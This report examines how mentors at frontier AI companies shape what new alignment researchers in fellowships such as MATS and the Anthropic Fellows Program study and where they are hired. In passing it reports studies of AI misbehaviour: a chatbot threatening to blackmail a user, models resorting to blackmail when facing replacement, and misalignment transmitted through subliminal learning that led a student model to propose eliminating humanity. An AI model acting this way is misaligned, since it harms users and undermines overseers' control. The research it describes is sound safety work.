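# How mentors at frontier AI companies influence what new alignment researchers study and where they are hired

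## Mentored fellowships, frontier companies and the kinds of alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Many newcomers now enter the field through mentored fellowships, which pay them to work full-time for a few months on a research project under an experienced researcher. Many mentors work at frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. (People in the field often call these companies "labs".) Some fellows later get jobs at their mentors' companies. Researchers disagree about whether this route also pulls newcomers toward some kinds of alignment research over others, and whether that would be bad.

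The word "alignment" is used loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers discussed in May 2026, uses it to mean creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It notes that the current emphasis is on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Its example is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them, behaviour that nobody had intended.

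Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that "alignment" refers to three different aims: making AI that reliably does its tasks, making AI that does not make society worse, and preventing a takeover by future AI that pursues its own goals. They trace the phrase "AI alignment" to writing on takeover from around 2016. The aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer things up improves reliability, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent without adding a safeguard. So two people can agree on a project's results and still disagree about whether it is good alignment research.

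### Why a fellowship and not a doctorate

People usually enter a science through a doctorate, but many in alignment treat it as optional. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a former doctoral student in Germany, gives several reasons. A doctorate takes three to seven years, which is a long time for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. Universities have little computing power and no access to the internals of the most advanced models. Academics learn late, or never, which problems the companies are struggling with, and machine learning employers care more about demonstrated work than degrees. A commenter under Adam Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* reports that almost everyone they know avoids the degree for personal reasons, with short timelines as an additional reason.

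The case for a PhD is mostly about freedom, some of which a fellow gives up to be closer to the companies. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that a doctoral student can often work on their own ideas, whereas an employee takes direction from someone else, and that a PhD is steadier than a string of short grants. It is partly aimed at people who have just finished a fellowship and have no firm plans, so a researcher can do both. Even the former student grants that a doctorate is a good place to have ideas, watch them fail and get better at judging them, and that adoption by companies is the wrong test for fundamental research.

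Fellowships also help employers decide whom to hire. For MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors, which makes a bad hire more damaging. Employers therefore value direct experience of working with a candidate more than publications, and a fellowship provides months of it. Teichman presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS itself runs fellowships, but the explanation is plausible.

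### MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS in late 2021 as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. Its only mentor was Evan Hubinger. In the trial round, participants spent ten hours a week for six weeks on Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and expanded an existing piece of alignment writing. Those who did well could then spend two months on a problem from Hubinger's list of problems. When a reader asked what "alignment theory" meant, an organizer answered that it was reasoning about alignment from first principles "rather than running actual experiments". For the winter 2022 cohort, SERI listed 17 mentors, including theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth and experimenters such as Neel Nanda and Owain Evans.

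The program is now an independent nonprofit and much larger. More than 527 researchers have trained there, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors come from frontier companies, the UK's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and small theory groups. Each fellow joins a stream, a group of fellows and mentors who work on one research agenda. The streams belong to seven broad tracks, one of them for theory. MATS set out to train theorists, but its largest track is now the empirical one. The cause can't be determined from this change alone.

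A cohort lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Fellows in the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 will receive $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and a computing budget. After the main phase, about three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

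Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, which it announced as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, with a first cohort in March 2025. It has since cut the term to four months and says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows work on empirical questions that fit the company's research priorities and aim to produce a public output, usually a paper. Applicants don't need a doctorate or earlier publications. According to UChicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows are not employees and mostly use open models and public interfaces instead of the company's internal systems. The stipend is $3,850 a week. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, lists the program's five workstreams as of June 2026 as safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Because of this range, the fellows Anthropic counts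 are not necessarily all alignment researchers.

All mentors in the Anthropic program, but only some at MATS, are company mentors, meaning frontier company employees who supervise fellows' projects. The two programs overlap. Anthropic mentors run a stream at MATS, and at least one project, on AI agents that exploit flaws in blockchain contracts, belonged to both programs. Comparable programs include SPAR, whose mentors offer projects on topics from deception detectors to biosecurity policy, and a pilot fellowship that OpenAI scheduled from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI (2026) said it was interested in "empirically grounded" work for the fellowship.

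### What fellows can work on

Empirical alignment research tests hypotheses by running experiments on existing AI models. One project by Anthropic fellows studied what they named subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the preference, though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both had the same underlying base model. A team can run an experiment like this within a fellowship, and anyone can look at the outcome.

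Theoretical research relies mainly on mathematics or conceptual argument. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, asks how to design an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. The proposed agent has five separate objectives, ranked in strict order of priority: deference to humans, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and a bounded reward for the task. Because of this ranking, no amount of task reward can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a one-round game with an off switch and incomplete information. A second theorem covers games with many rounds, in which the agent may create other agents. If the agent has learned each objective to within a mean-squared error ε, and its plans are within ε of optimal, then the probability that it violates any of the safety criteria stays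 below a fixed bound. The theorem does not establish whether anyone can train a real model to meet those conditions.

Agent foundations is a theoretical branch of alignment research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and when people can trust them. Abram Demski, who mentors a MATS stream on it, argues in MATS's *Abram Demski* against relying on experiments here, because intelligent agents can deliberately break patterns that had held up well in observation. In one of his projects, as MATS describes it, he uses two idealized reasoners called logical inductors, one to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and the other to represent progress by AI, and asks when one should trust the other. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that a logical inductor gives every arithmetical sentence a price each day, as if it were a stock, while a slow process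 of deduction reveals more and more theorems. By definition, no trader who computes in polynomial time and takes bounded risk can make unlimited profit against these prices, so they serve as sensible degrees of confidence in statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

Long-horizon research is work that is expected to take years to produce results, or that concerns systems that do not yet exist. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, for example, aims to describe both general intelligence and value alignment mathematically, using tools from computational learning theory and algorithmic information theory, according to MATS's *Agent Foundations*. The agenda is too large to finish in a twelve-week program, so a fellow takes a piece of it, and MATS expects many of its theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program ends.

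Both theoretical and experimental research can address the short term or the long term. Demski has a second, more speculative line of work, in which he guesses what practical advice his theory might eventually yield and turns the guesses into ideas for near-term machine learning. Another stream in the theory track studies how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct, and its papers often pair a theorem with an experiment on a real model. A third builds mathematical theories of faults in present-day models, and MATS lists it under both theory and empirical work. The "Science of Scheming" stream is empirical but also long-horizon by the definition above, because it runs experiments on today's models to learn how future ones might come to deceive their developers. Its mentors do not consider current models to be schemers. A fall in either theory projects or long-horizon work would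 therefore not prove a fall in the other.

### Work that a company researcher can judge

In this report, research is "lab-legible" if researchers at a frontier company can readily judge its value by their own standards. Levine instead uses "legible" to describe AI whose inner workings humans can understand, and the writer Wei Dai uses it to describe safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can recognize.

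Research can be easy for a lab to evaluate without being useful to the company. Anthropic fellows put 16 models from several companies into simulated offices and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Any safety researcher can see why that result matters, but it is unlikely to help sell the models. Some useful work is also hard to judge from outside the company. Teichman's interviewees pointed out that a safety fix in a commercial product has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and that nobody outside a frontier company can study this trade-off. A fellow's idea might improve the product without anyone being able to tell during the fellowship.

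Research can still be difficult when its results are easy to check. One group of fellows built and released a method for tracing some of the internal steps by which a language model arrives at an output. That is demanding work, but a company researcher can test it by running the tool, changing one of the model's internal features and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

Pure theory best shows that a result can be publishable, and even correct, without being clearly useful to a frontier company. Levine retells a theorem about FairBot, a program that plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if and only if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they might seem to wait for each other forever. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will find the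 proof it needs and cooperate. Arithmetic can verify this, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves a sentence of that form, it also proves φ, so both programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since had a computer check this kind of argument, so its correctness is not in doubt. It is much harder to say how useful the argument is to a team that must decide whether next year's model is safe to release, and the proof does not help with that.

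### Two claims that people run together

People who say that company mentors shape the field may mean that these mentors lead fellows into jobs at their own companies. Or they may mean that newcomers study different topics than they otherwise would because company researchers do so much of the mentoring.

Some fellows go on to work at their mentor's company. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023 under Hubinger, who had by then moved to Anthropic. She wrote a paper on steering a language model through its internal activations, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored fellows herself. Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows have joined it full-time. These hires do not show that mentors changed anyone's topic, because company mentors may select applicants who already want to run experiments on language models. Anthropic also hired Johannes Treutlein, whose earlier work was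 theoretical. He worked under Hubinger in 2022, when Hubinger was still at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theory, and his papers from that time were on the risks of predictive models and the mathematics of honest forecasting. He then began a doctorate at Berkeley and joined Anthropic in 2024.

The claim about topics could likewise be true even if the companies hired no fellows. Each fellow would still spend four months on a company's questions, and fellows who hoped for an offer might choose their topics accordingly. Mentors outside the companies also change what people study. Thomas Larsen told MATS that before the program he was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory from Kosoy's agenda, "because I liked math". He left with a different view of which parts of the problem mattered. His mentors were Wentworth and Nate Soares, neither of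 whom worked at a frontier company. MATS chose these testimonials for its own website, so they show what can happen but not how often. But if theorists also redirect their fellows, a change of topic under a company mentor is not enough to show company influence. That would require a comparison with similar fellows under other mentors.

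## How a company mentor's project becomes a fellow's project

Company mentors usually bring project ideas and let fellows choose among them, as do many independent mentors. They differ in how many ideas they offer and how much of the project they let fellows decide.

### The Anthropic stream at MATS

Fellows narrow their choice of topic before they arrive. Applicants to MATS first choose tracks. Those who pass a central evaluation then rank the streams they want to join, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, covers the 108 people who accepted an offer. It found that 37% joined the stream they had ranked first, and 61% joined one of their top three. About a fifth joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. The rest joined one they had not ranked, often because they had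 not submitted a list. So most fellows had asked for the area they ended up in, although many had preferred something else.

MATS's *Anthropic* lists eleven mentors in the Anthropic stream, all of them Anthropic employees, and a single application covers them all. Their projects are experiments on large language models, so someone who wants to prove theorems about idealized agents would have little reason to apply. Some projects involve building "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study how misbehaviour arises. Others are about AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, or scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The list also includes security, model welfare and the study of models' internals.

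At the start of the program, Anthropic runs a "Project Pitch Session". In summer 2026 the pitchers were to include dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations, and MATS called the arrangement the "megastream". Fellows then have about a week to "derisk" the projects that interest them, which means testing an idea enough to see whether it is likely to work. They submit their preferences, and the stream assigns projects from the second week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, so a fellow in the Anthropic stream can end up working mainly for someone from a nonprofit. Other supervisors who like the project can join as co-mentors.

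The fellow decides which pitches to try and how to rank them, and may also pitch their own project. MATS does not report how often fellows do this. A fellow's own idea presumably still needs a supervisor willing to take it on, and it competes with dozens of projects that already have one. Once work begins, fellows meet their mentors weekly, and some teams also meet daily without their mentors. Fellows thus have plenty of say over daily experiments, but the primary mentor is the main decision-maker at the project's key milestones.

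### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's own program works in much the same way, but the ideas are pitched by a narrower group, Anthropic's mentors. Fellows choose an idea and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic also gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $60,000 over the four-month program. Researchers from outside the company can join a project as mentors, but Anthropic's staff lead the program's research areas. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic advertised research areas close to those of its MATS stream: scalable oversight, robustness and control, model organisms, model internals, and AI welfare.

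Here the employer explicitly influences the choice of topics. Projects must be empirical and "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities", so a mentor's purely mathematical project would fall outside the program's terms. Anthropic also advertises for people who are excited to move into full-time empirical work, so many fellows would probably have chosen such topics anyway.

### Who sets the topic in other streams

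The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. One of its problems is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. ARC wants algorithms that work out the answer from the network's structure and can compete with sampling. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, ARC pairs each fellow with a suitable mentor, and together they choose a project based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Most of its fellows work on more than one project. ARC gives fellows a say in their projects, but it holds them to its own agenda about as firmly as Anthropic does.

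Abram Demski, who works independently, allows "some flexibility". According to MATS, he tells fellows where his research on trust between agents stands, asks what interests them, and aims to agree on a topic by the second week. The Anthropic stream has the same deadline. Demski's fellows can negotiate with him directly, but only within his line of research. Fellows at Anthropic's pitch session hear from dozens of people and probably have more distinct projects to choose from, though nearly all are experiments on language models.

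Neel Nanda leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of models. He starts by asking what stands between the present situation and a good one by the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He then keeps only the problems that researchers can make progress on with today's models. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to understand networks from the inside. He now does less basic science and more work on practical problems, such as monitoring models for harmful behaviour. Nanda has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, so a change in his views may change what many newcomers work on. His stated reasons don't settle whether his employer influenced this change.

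Nanda can also influence topics without assigning any. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), an announcement on an academic mailing list, describes a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, some of whom continue to the full program. For the previous cohort, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice. He gave them a long list of suggestions and said he would be more excited by work that matched his interests. The exploration phase ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda planned to take about eight people forward, based largely on the sprint, after they had spent weeks learning what he considers a good problem.

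Other MATS streams are stricter or looser than any of these. Mentors in one stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". MATS reports that another mentor, who reverse-engineers neural networks, refuses to tell fellows what to work on because he thinks good research depends on their own motivation. He would still like their projects to draw on his method. A stream on how society can cope with AI asks fellows for proposals right away and spends a week or two improving them.

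John Wentworth, a theorist, gave fellows unusual freedom in an early MATS cohort. Three of them wrote in *How Not to Choose a Research Project*, three weeks into the program, that they had spent the whole first week choosing a project. One of their ideas was to experiment on a language model by looking at how reinforcement learning changes its weights, hoping to learn what makes a system agentic. This is only one group, but their idea is a reason to doubt that fellows would all turn to theory if company mentors stopped pitching projects.

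ARC and Demski also keep fellows within their agendas, so a project assigned by a company mentor is not in itself a sign of the company's influence. Showing that influence would require evidence that the mentor would have offered something different while working elsewhere. Career histories provide a little evidence of this kind. ARC's executive director, Jacob Hilton, worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback and on how performance grows with scale, and now leads a group devoted to theory. His topics changed with his employer, but he may well have moved because he wanted to do theory, in which case his interests explain both the job and the topics.

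Organizations other than the companies also use fellowships to recruit. ARC asks that its fellows be potentially interested in joining full-time by September 2027. Evans, who directs the independent research group Truthful AI, expects to hire some of the people his team supervises in the Astra fellowship. Fellows at ARC or under Evans also have a reason to work on what their mentors value.

### What fits into the time and budget

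Whoever the mentor is, the choice of topic depends partly on how much time fellows have. The autumn 2026 cohort at MATS had ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4. Fellows who settle on a project during the second week have a little over eight weeks left to work on it. They traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program and present their results at a symposium at the end.

In the Anthropic stream, the trial week already favours questions that can be tested quickly. In a week, a fellow can further train a small model, ask it a few hundred questions and see whether an effect appears. It is much harder to find out in a week whether a new definition of trust is the right one. ARC warns applicants that its researchers spend a lot of their time looking for the correct way to formalize a problem, often without a precise goal. Someone who does this for ten weeks may finish with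 a better question but no answer, which can be real progress but is hard to present on a poster.

Money limits experiments more than it limits theory. According to MATS, fellows in technical tracks of its winter 2027 cohort can get up to $16,000 a month for computing, which is close to the budget at Anthropic. This pays for many queries to commercial models and for further training of open ones, but it is far less than the cost of training a frontier model from scratch. A fellow who wants to know how misaligned goals arise over a full training run must therefore use a small model or study only the last stages of training. Theorists need little computing, so the budget doesn't limit their work, but they can hardly use support that is worth tens of thousands of dollars to an experimenter.

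Anthropic's fellows do most of their work outside the company's internal systems, so they can't study some of the questions most useful to its product teams. This is some evidence that fellows aren't simply doing the company's work for it.

The expectation of a paper may also influence the choice of project. When Anthropic announced its program, it wanted every fellow to finish with a research paper as first or joint first author. In its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts, it reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. It now says that over 65% of a larger group have published work from their fellowship. The two figures may not count the same things, and some recent fellows may still be writing, but a paper is the normal result. Fellows and mentors who want one therefore have reason to prefer questions that will give them something worth reporting whatever the answer is.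 A short experiment often does this, while a failed attempt at a proof may yield nothing publishable, although a counterexample can be a result too.

Fellows in MATS's theory track can finish with a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result instead of a paper. MATS still expects something concrete by the end of the program, and it names safety teams at frontier companies, theorists and academic venues among the intended audiences.

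A fellow who gets a 6- to 12-month extension can spend nine to fifteen months on a problem, including the main phase, which is enough time to abandon a first formalization and try another. MATS also expects extension fellows to work with a high degree of autonomy. But it says admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the milestones from the first 12 weeks. A fellow whose question takes a long time to answer must still show early progress, and one who wants to switch to a topic the mentor dislikes may struggle to get the endorsement. MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants, but the requirements may still affect what fellows choose in week two, when they don't yet know whether they will get more time.

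### From pitch to paper: subliminal learning

Anthropic's project on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, suited these limits well. The fellows were Alex Cloud and Minh Le, and their mentors included Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for signs of deception in models' internal processes, and Owain Evans of Truthful AI. Anthropic credits all four but does not say who proposed the idea. Either mentor could plausibly have done so. Evans had his own research on strange effects of training, including the finding that a model trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general. The project therefore shows how a fellowship turns an idea into a paper, but not that the company chose the topic.

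The experiment needed no access to Anthropic's systems. The researchers mainly used OpenAI's models, which they trained through the company's public interface, and they reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They could make a teacher simply by instructing a model to be obsessed with an animal before it wrote its numbers.

In the main test, with GPT-4.1, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time. Control students, which had learned from a neutral model's numbers, did so 12% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. For the misaligned teachers, the researchers also filtered out numbers with negative associations, such as 666. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one of the resulting students proposed eliminating humanity.

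Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that she suspected the filter had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not pick out the ones linked to a trait better than chance. Evans gave another answer in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. If the numbers carried some hidden association with owls, a model from a different company should pick up the preference too, since all these models learn from similar text. But the preference did not pass between, for example, a GPT model and a Llama model. His argument is persuasive, although it depends on different models having learned the same associations.

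The researchers also had a theoretical result, which is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that a small change d to the teacher's weights makes it like owls. Let J be the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of that direction with d is ‖Jd‖², which is never negative. So the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly toward that change, even if the input was a list of numbers. The argument does not hold if the two models start from different weights, which is consistent with the experiments. It also covers only one small step and does not predict how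 strong the effect will be in a real model.

The first Anthropic fellows started in March 2025, and by September Evans's website listed the paper among his recent work, so the preprint took about six months at most. *Nature* published the study on April 15, 2026, more than a year after the program began. A fellowship is long enough to produce a preprint of this kind, but not to complete the journal's review.

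It also left open why a liking for owls should be connected to a choice of numbers. In the 2026 interview, Evans said that researchers still don't really know. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a follow-up from June 2026, attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The follow-up focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models through its interface, so the explanation may not apply to the GPT experiments. If the explanation is right, the original finding is narrower than it first seemed, though still relevant to anyone who uses LoRA to train one model on another's output.

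Cloud now works on Anthropic's alignment team and mentors at MATS, where he can offer his own projects. According to MATS's *Alex Cloud*, his interests include using distillation, the training of one model on another's output, to make models reliably forget what they have learned.

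## What company safety teams hire for, and how that shapes selection

Fellowships choose people partly for the skills employers want, and MATS has interviewed employers about those skills twice. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. It used the interviews to distinguish three types of researcher. Iterators are strong experimenters who test an idea, learn from the result and quickly run the next test. Connectors link theory to experiment and open new research directions. Amplifiers know enough to contribute to research but are best at managing people and projects.

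In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd called Neel Nanda and Anthropic's Ethan Perez Iterators. He called Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who helped start the field of AI control, a Connector. Connectors differ from pure theorists in that most can design and run experiments. MATS thought in 2024 that there were few jobs for people who wanted to do pure theory.

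Safety teams at frontier companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning. They had a long backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also required strong software skills, because a weak programmer can get lost in a frontier company's code. Small nonprofits also wanted Iterators, since most had a founder with an idea and needed people to pursue it. Universities wanted Iterators most too, though they rated Connectors more highly than the companies did. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first.

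The number of vacancies is a poor measure of how much the field needs Connectors. Kidd says hardly anyone hires them, because the good ones are already well known and often run their own organizations. An employer that already has a research agenda has little use for someone who wants to set another, though the field as a whole might still gain a lot from a new agenda.

### What coding agents change

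In Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025, employers still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the daily work of running experiments. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Teams were moving toward agents that build whole software features on their own. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

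Teichman's interviewees reported that coding agents help senior engineers more than junior ones, even though agents can supply skills that beginners lack. Senior engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly, and they correct it. Junior engineers often accept the output, and someone has to rewrite the code later. The same probably applies to experiments. If an agent can run twenty variants overnight, a researcher's value depends more on choosing the right twenty and noticing when a result is an artefact.

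When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that he had not tested this formally, but thought the three types were still useful and the emphasis was shifting. He wrote that companies still want Iterators but admit that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years. They now want a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste", meaning very good judgment about which questions to pursue.

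Kidd also told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone still wanted to hire Iterators, but he expected Amplifiers to be the most sought after within a year or two. One reason is that agents lower the technical skill a researcher needs, which makes the ability to manage people and AI systems relatively scarcer. Another is that fast-growing teams need new hires who can soon supervise others. By Kidd's account, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and one person on it had 18 direct reports.

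Teichman's interviewees and Kidd expect demand to grow for different types of researcher, but they agree that fast experimenting will lose value as a skill on its own. Neither forecast implies much more demand for pure theory. The Connectors whom employers expect to want can turn a new idea into a program of experiments, which agents would help carry out.

### What applicants have to show

The safety jobs that fellows get at frontier companies are mainly in research. According to Teichman, the companies fill jobs that put safety methods into products largely from their existing engineers, who know the company's systems. Fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have a relevant specialty such as evaluating language models.

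Anthropic looks for much the same qualities in fellows as in researchers. Its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts required fluency in Python, and the application process included technical assessments and a discussion of research. Anthropic also wanted fellows who were enthusiastic about empirical work, could implement ideas quickly and "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". It preferred interest in a job but did not require it, though someone who hoped to return to a mathematics department after four months could still reasonably conclude that they were not the kind of fellow Anthropic wanted.

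In the same advertisement, Anthropic describes AI research as an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science, and says it prefers a few large projects to many small puzzles. The hiring criteria follow from that view, and Anthropic would probably use them to select fellows even if it never hired any of them.

The Anthropic stream at MATS looks for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", which is close to the definition of an Iterator. Someone who directs coding agents well could also fit that description, so the skill required can change even if the criterion doesn't. Alex Cloud mentors in a stream with similar requirements. According to MATS's *Team Shard*, its ideal fellow knows machine learning engineering, programs well and can write up results as a paper.

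One MATS mentor, commenting on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), reported choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce visible results. Conceptual knowledge can matter even in experimental streams. Kidd warns that applicants who want to work with Perez or Shlegeris may do badly if they don't know what deceptive alignment is, which is when a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. But he says MATS doesn't put much emphasis on broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it.

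MATS also screens applicants before mentors see them. In the summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied, about 600 went on to apply to particular streams, and about 120 received offers. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives the formula for applicants to the empirical track:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering makes up half of technical execution, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics counts for only 7% of the total. MATS also adjusts the research score for relevance, multiplying it by 1 if an applicant's experience matches the chosen streams directly, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. If each skill is marked out of ten, an excellent researcher from a distant field would lose two points of the final score, while a perfect mark in mathematics adds only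 0.7. The formula favours people who have already done similar experiments. It does not apply to the theory track, so it can't by itself keep theorists out of MATS.

Mentors' own choices favored engineering less than the formula did. MATS compared the scores of applicants whom streams ranked with those of applicants they didn't. In interpretability streams, which study the insides of models, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly three times the odds of being ranked. In control and oversight streams, it was associated with odds only about 16% higher, while a similar difference in software engineering scores was associated with odds about 60% higher. These estimates are rough because interpretability streams ranked only 41 people between them, and control and oversight streams ranked 59. Both groups also include company and independent mentors, so the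 comparison is between research areas rather than employers.

Across all empirical streams, research skills were the best predictor of which applicants mentors ranked, and mathematics was second, according to MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*. The machine learning engineering score added nothing to the prediction. This is evidence against the idea that mentors simply pick the fastest coders, but they may still care about engineering. The applicants they saw had already passed a screen that rewarded it, and the score may overlap with the one for software.

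CodeSignal, a standard coding test, had more influence on admission to MATS than its usefulness seems to justify. An unsigned analysis by MATS (2026) compared pairs of admitted and rejected applicants across three cohorts and found that the admitted applicant had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had essentially no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Part of the reason may be that few people with low scores got in, which makes any correlation harder to see. The analysis still recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight, which may give some good researchers who are slow at timed coding a better chance of admission.

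### How MATS chooses mentors

The mix of fellows depends on who gets to mentor, because mentors do much of the selecting. At MATS, outside experts largely choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. MATS oversees each step and calls this arrangement a "chain of trust".

Daniel Filan of MATS described how the program chose mentors for winter 2024–25. MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows, but it planned for only 80. It invited about 30 experts to help, and 12 were available. They came from nonprofits, company safety teams, policy institutes and funders. They rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10, mostly within their own fields, and at least three advisors reviewed each application except one. MATS generally accepted people with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some with averages between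 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors shared biases.

MATS at first kept the advisors' names private so that the advisors could be frank. After a reader objected that outsiders couldn't judge the process from summary statistics, MATS named the ten who agreed to be identified. They included two company researchers, Perez and Nanda, who were also MATS mentors. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. Company researchers thus helped decide who else could mentor, but they were a minority of the named advisors.

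Six of the 12 advisors worked on control or on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and only one worked on agent foundations, a more theoretical area. MATS paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. This protects theorists from reviewers who don't understand their work, but it may also make an application depend heavily on one person's opinion.

In that round, the process did not noticeably reduce the share of mentors in the track closest to theory. This track, which MATS called "agency", covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and the learning of human values. It had 17% of the applicants and 16% of the accepted mentors. Interpretability's share fell the most, with 7 of 24 applicants accepted, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. Agency's share might have been lower if some mentors had not been picked for variety. Some theorists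 also may not have applied because they expected to be rejected.

These picks reflect an older policy. In its review of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS said it wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets". It reasoned that a mentor's value depends on who else is in the program. A tenth mentor on a popular topic may add less than the first on a neglected one, even if advisors rate the tenth more highly. Kidd has since referred to a "research diversity metric" in mentor selection. He believes it has helped the number of strong Connectors grow along with the program, although their share of each cohort seems to have fallen.

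MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. Its mix of topics used to depend on who volunteered, and now depends much more on the taste of the advisors on its selection committee. By January 2026 the committee had grown to between 20 and 40 people, and Kidd described its ratings as the main determinant of MATS's mix of tracks. The lower acceptance rate gives any bias the committee has a larger effect, though it doesn't show which topics the committee favours.

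One commenter under Kidd's post complained that MATS had removed nearly all the mentors who worked on "real problems" in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, that the committee advising on them included experts in their field, and that MATS had also considered feedback from their past fellows. The commenter conceded that the comment had offered no argument and that Kidd was right about the two mentors, but still held that deferring to a committee does not excuse MATS from judging which research matters. This seems fair, because a committee drawn from the field will tend to reproduce the field's priorities, and MATS chooses who sits on it.

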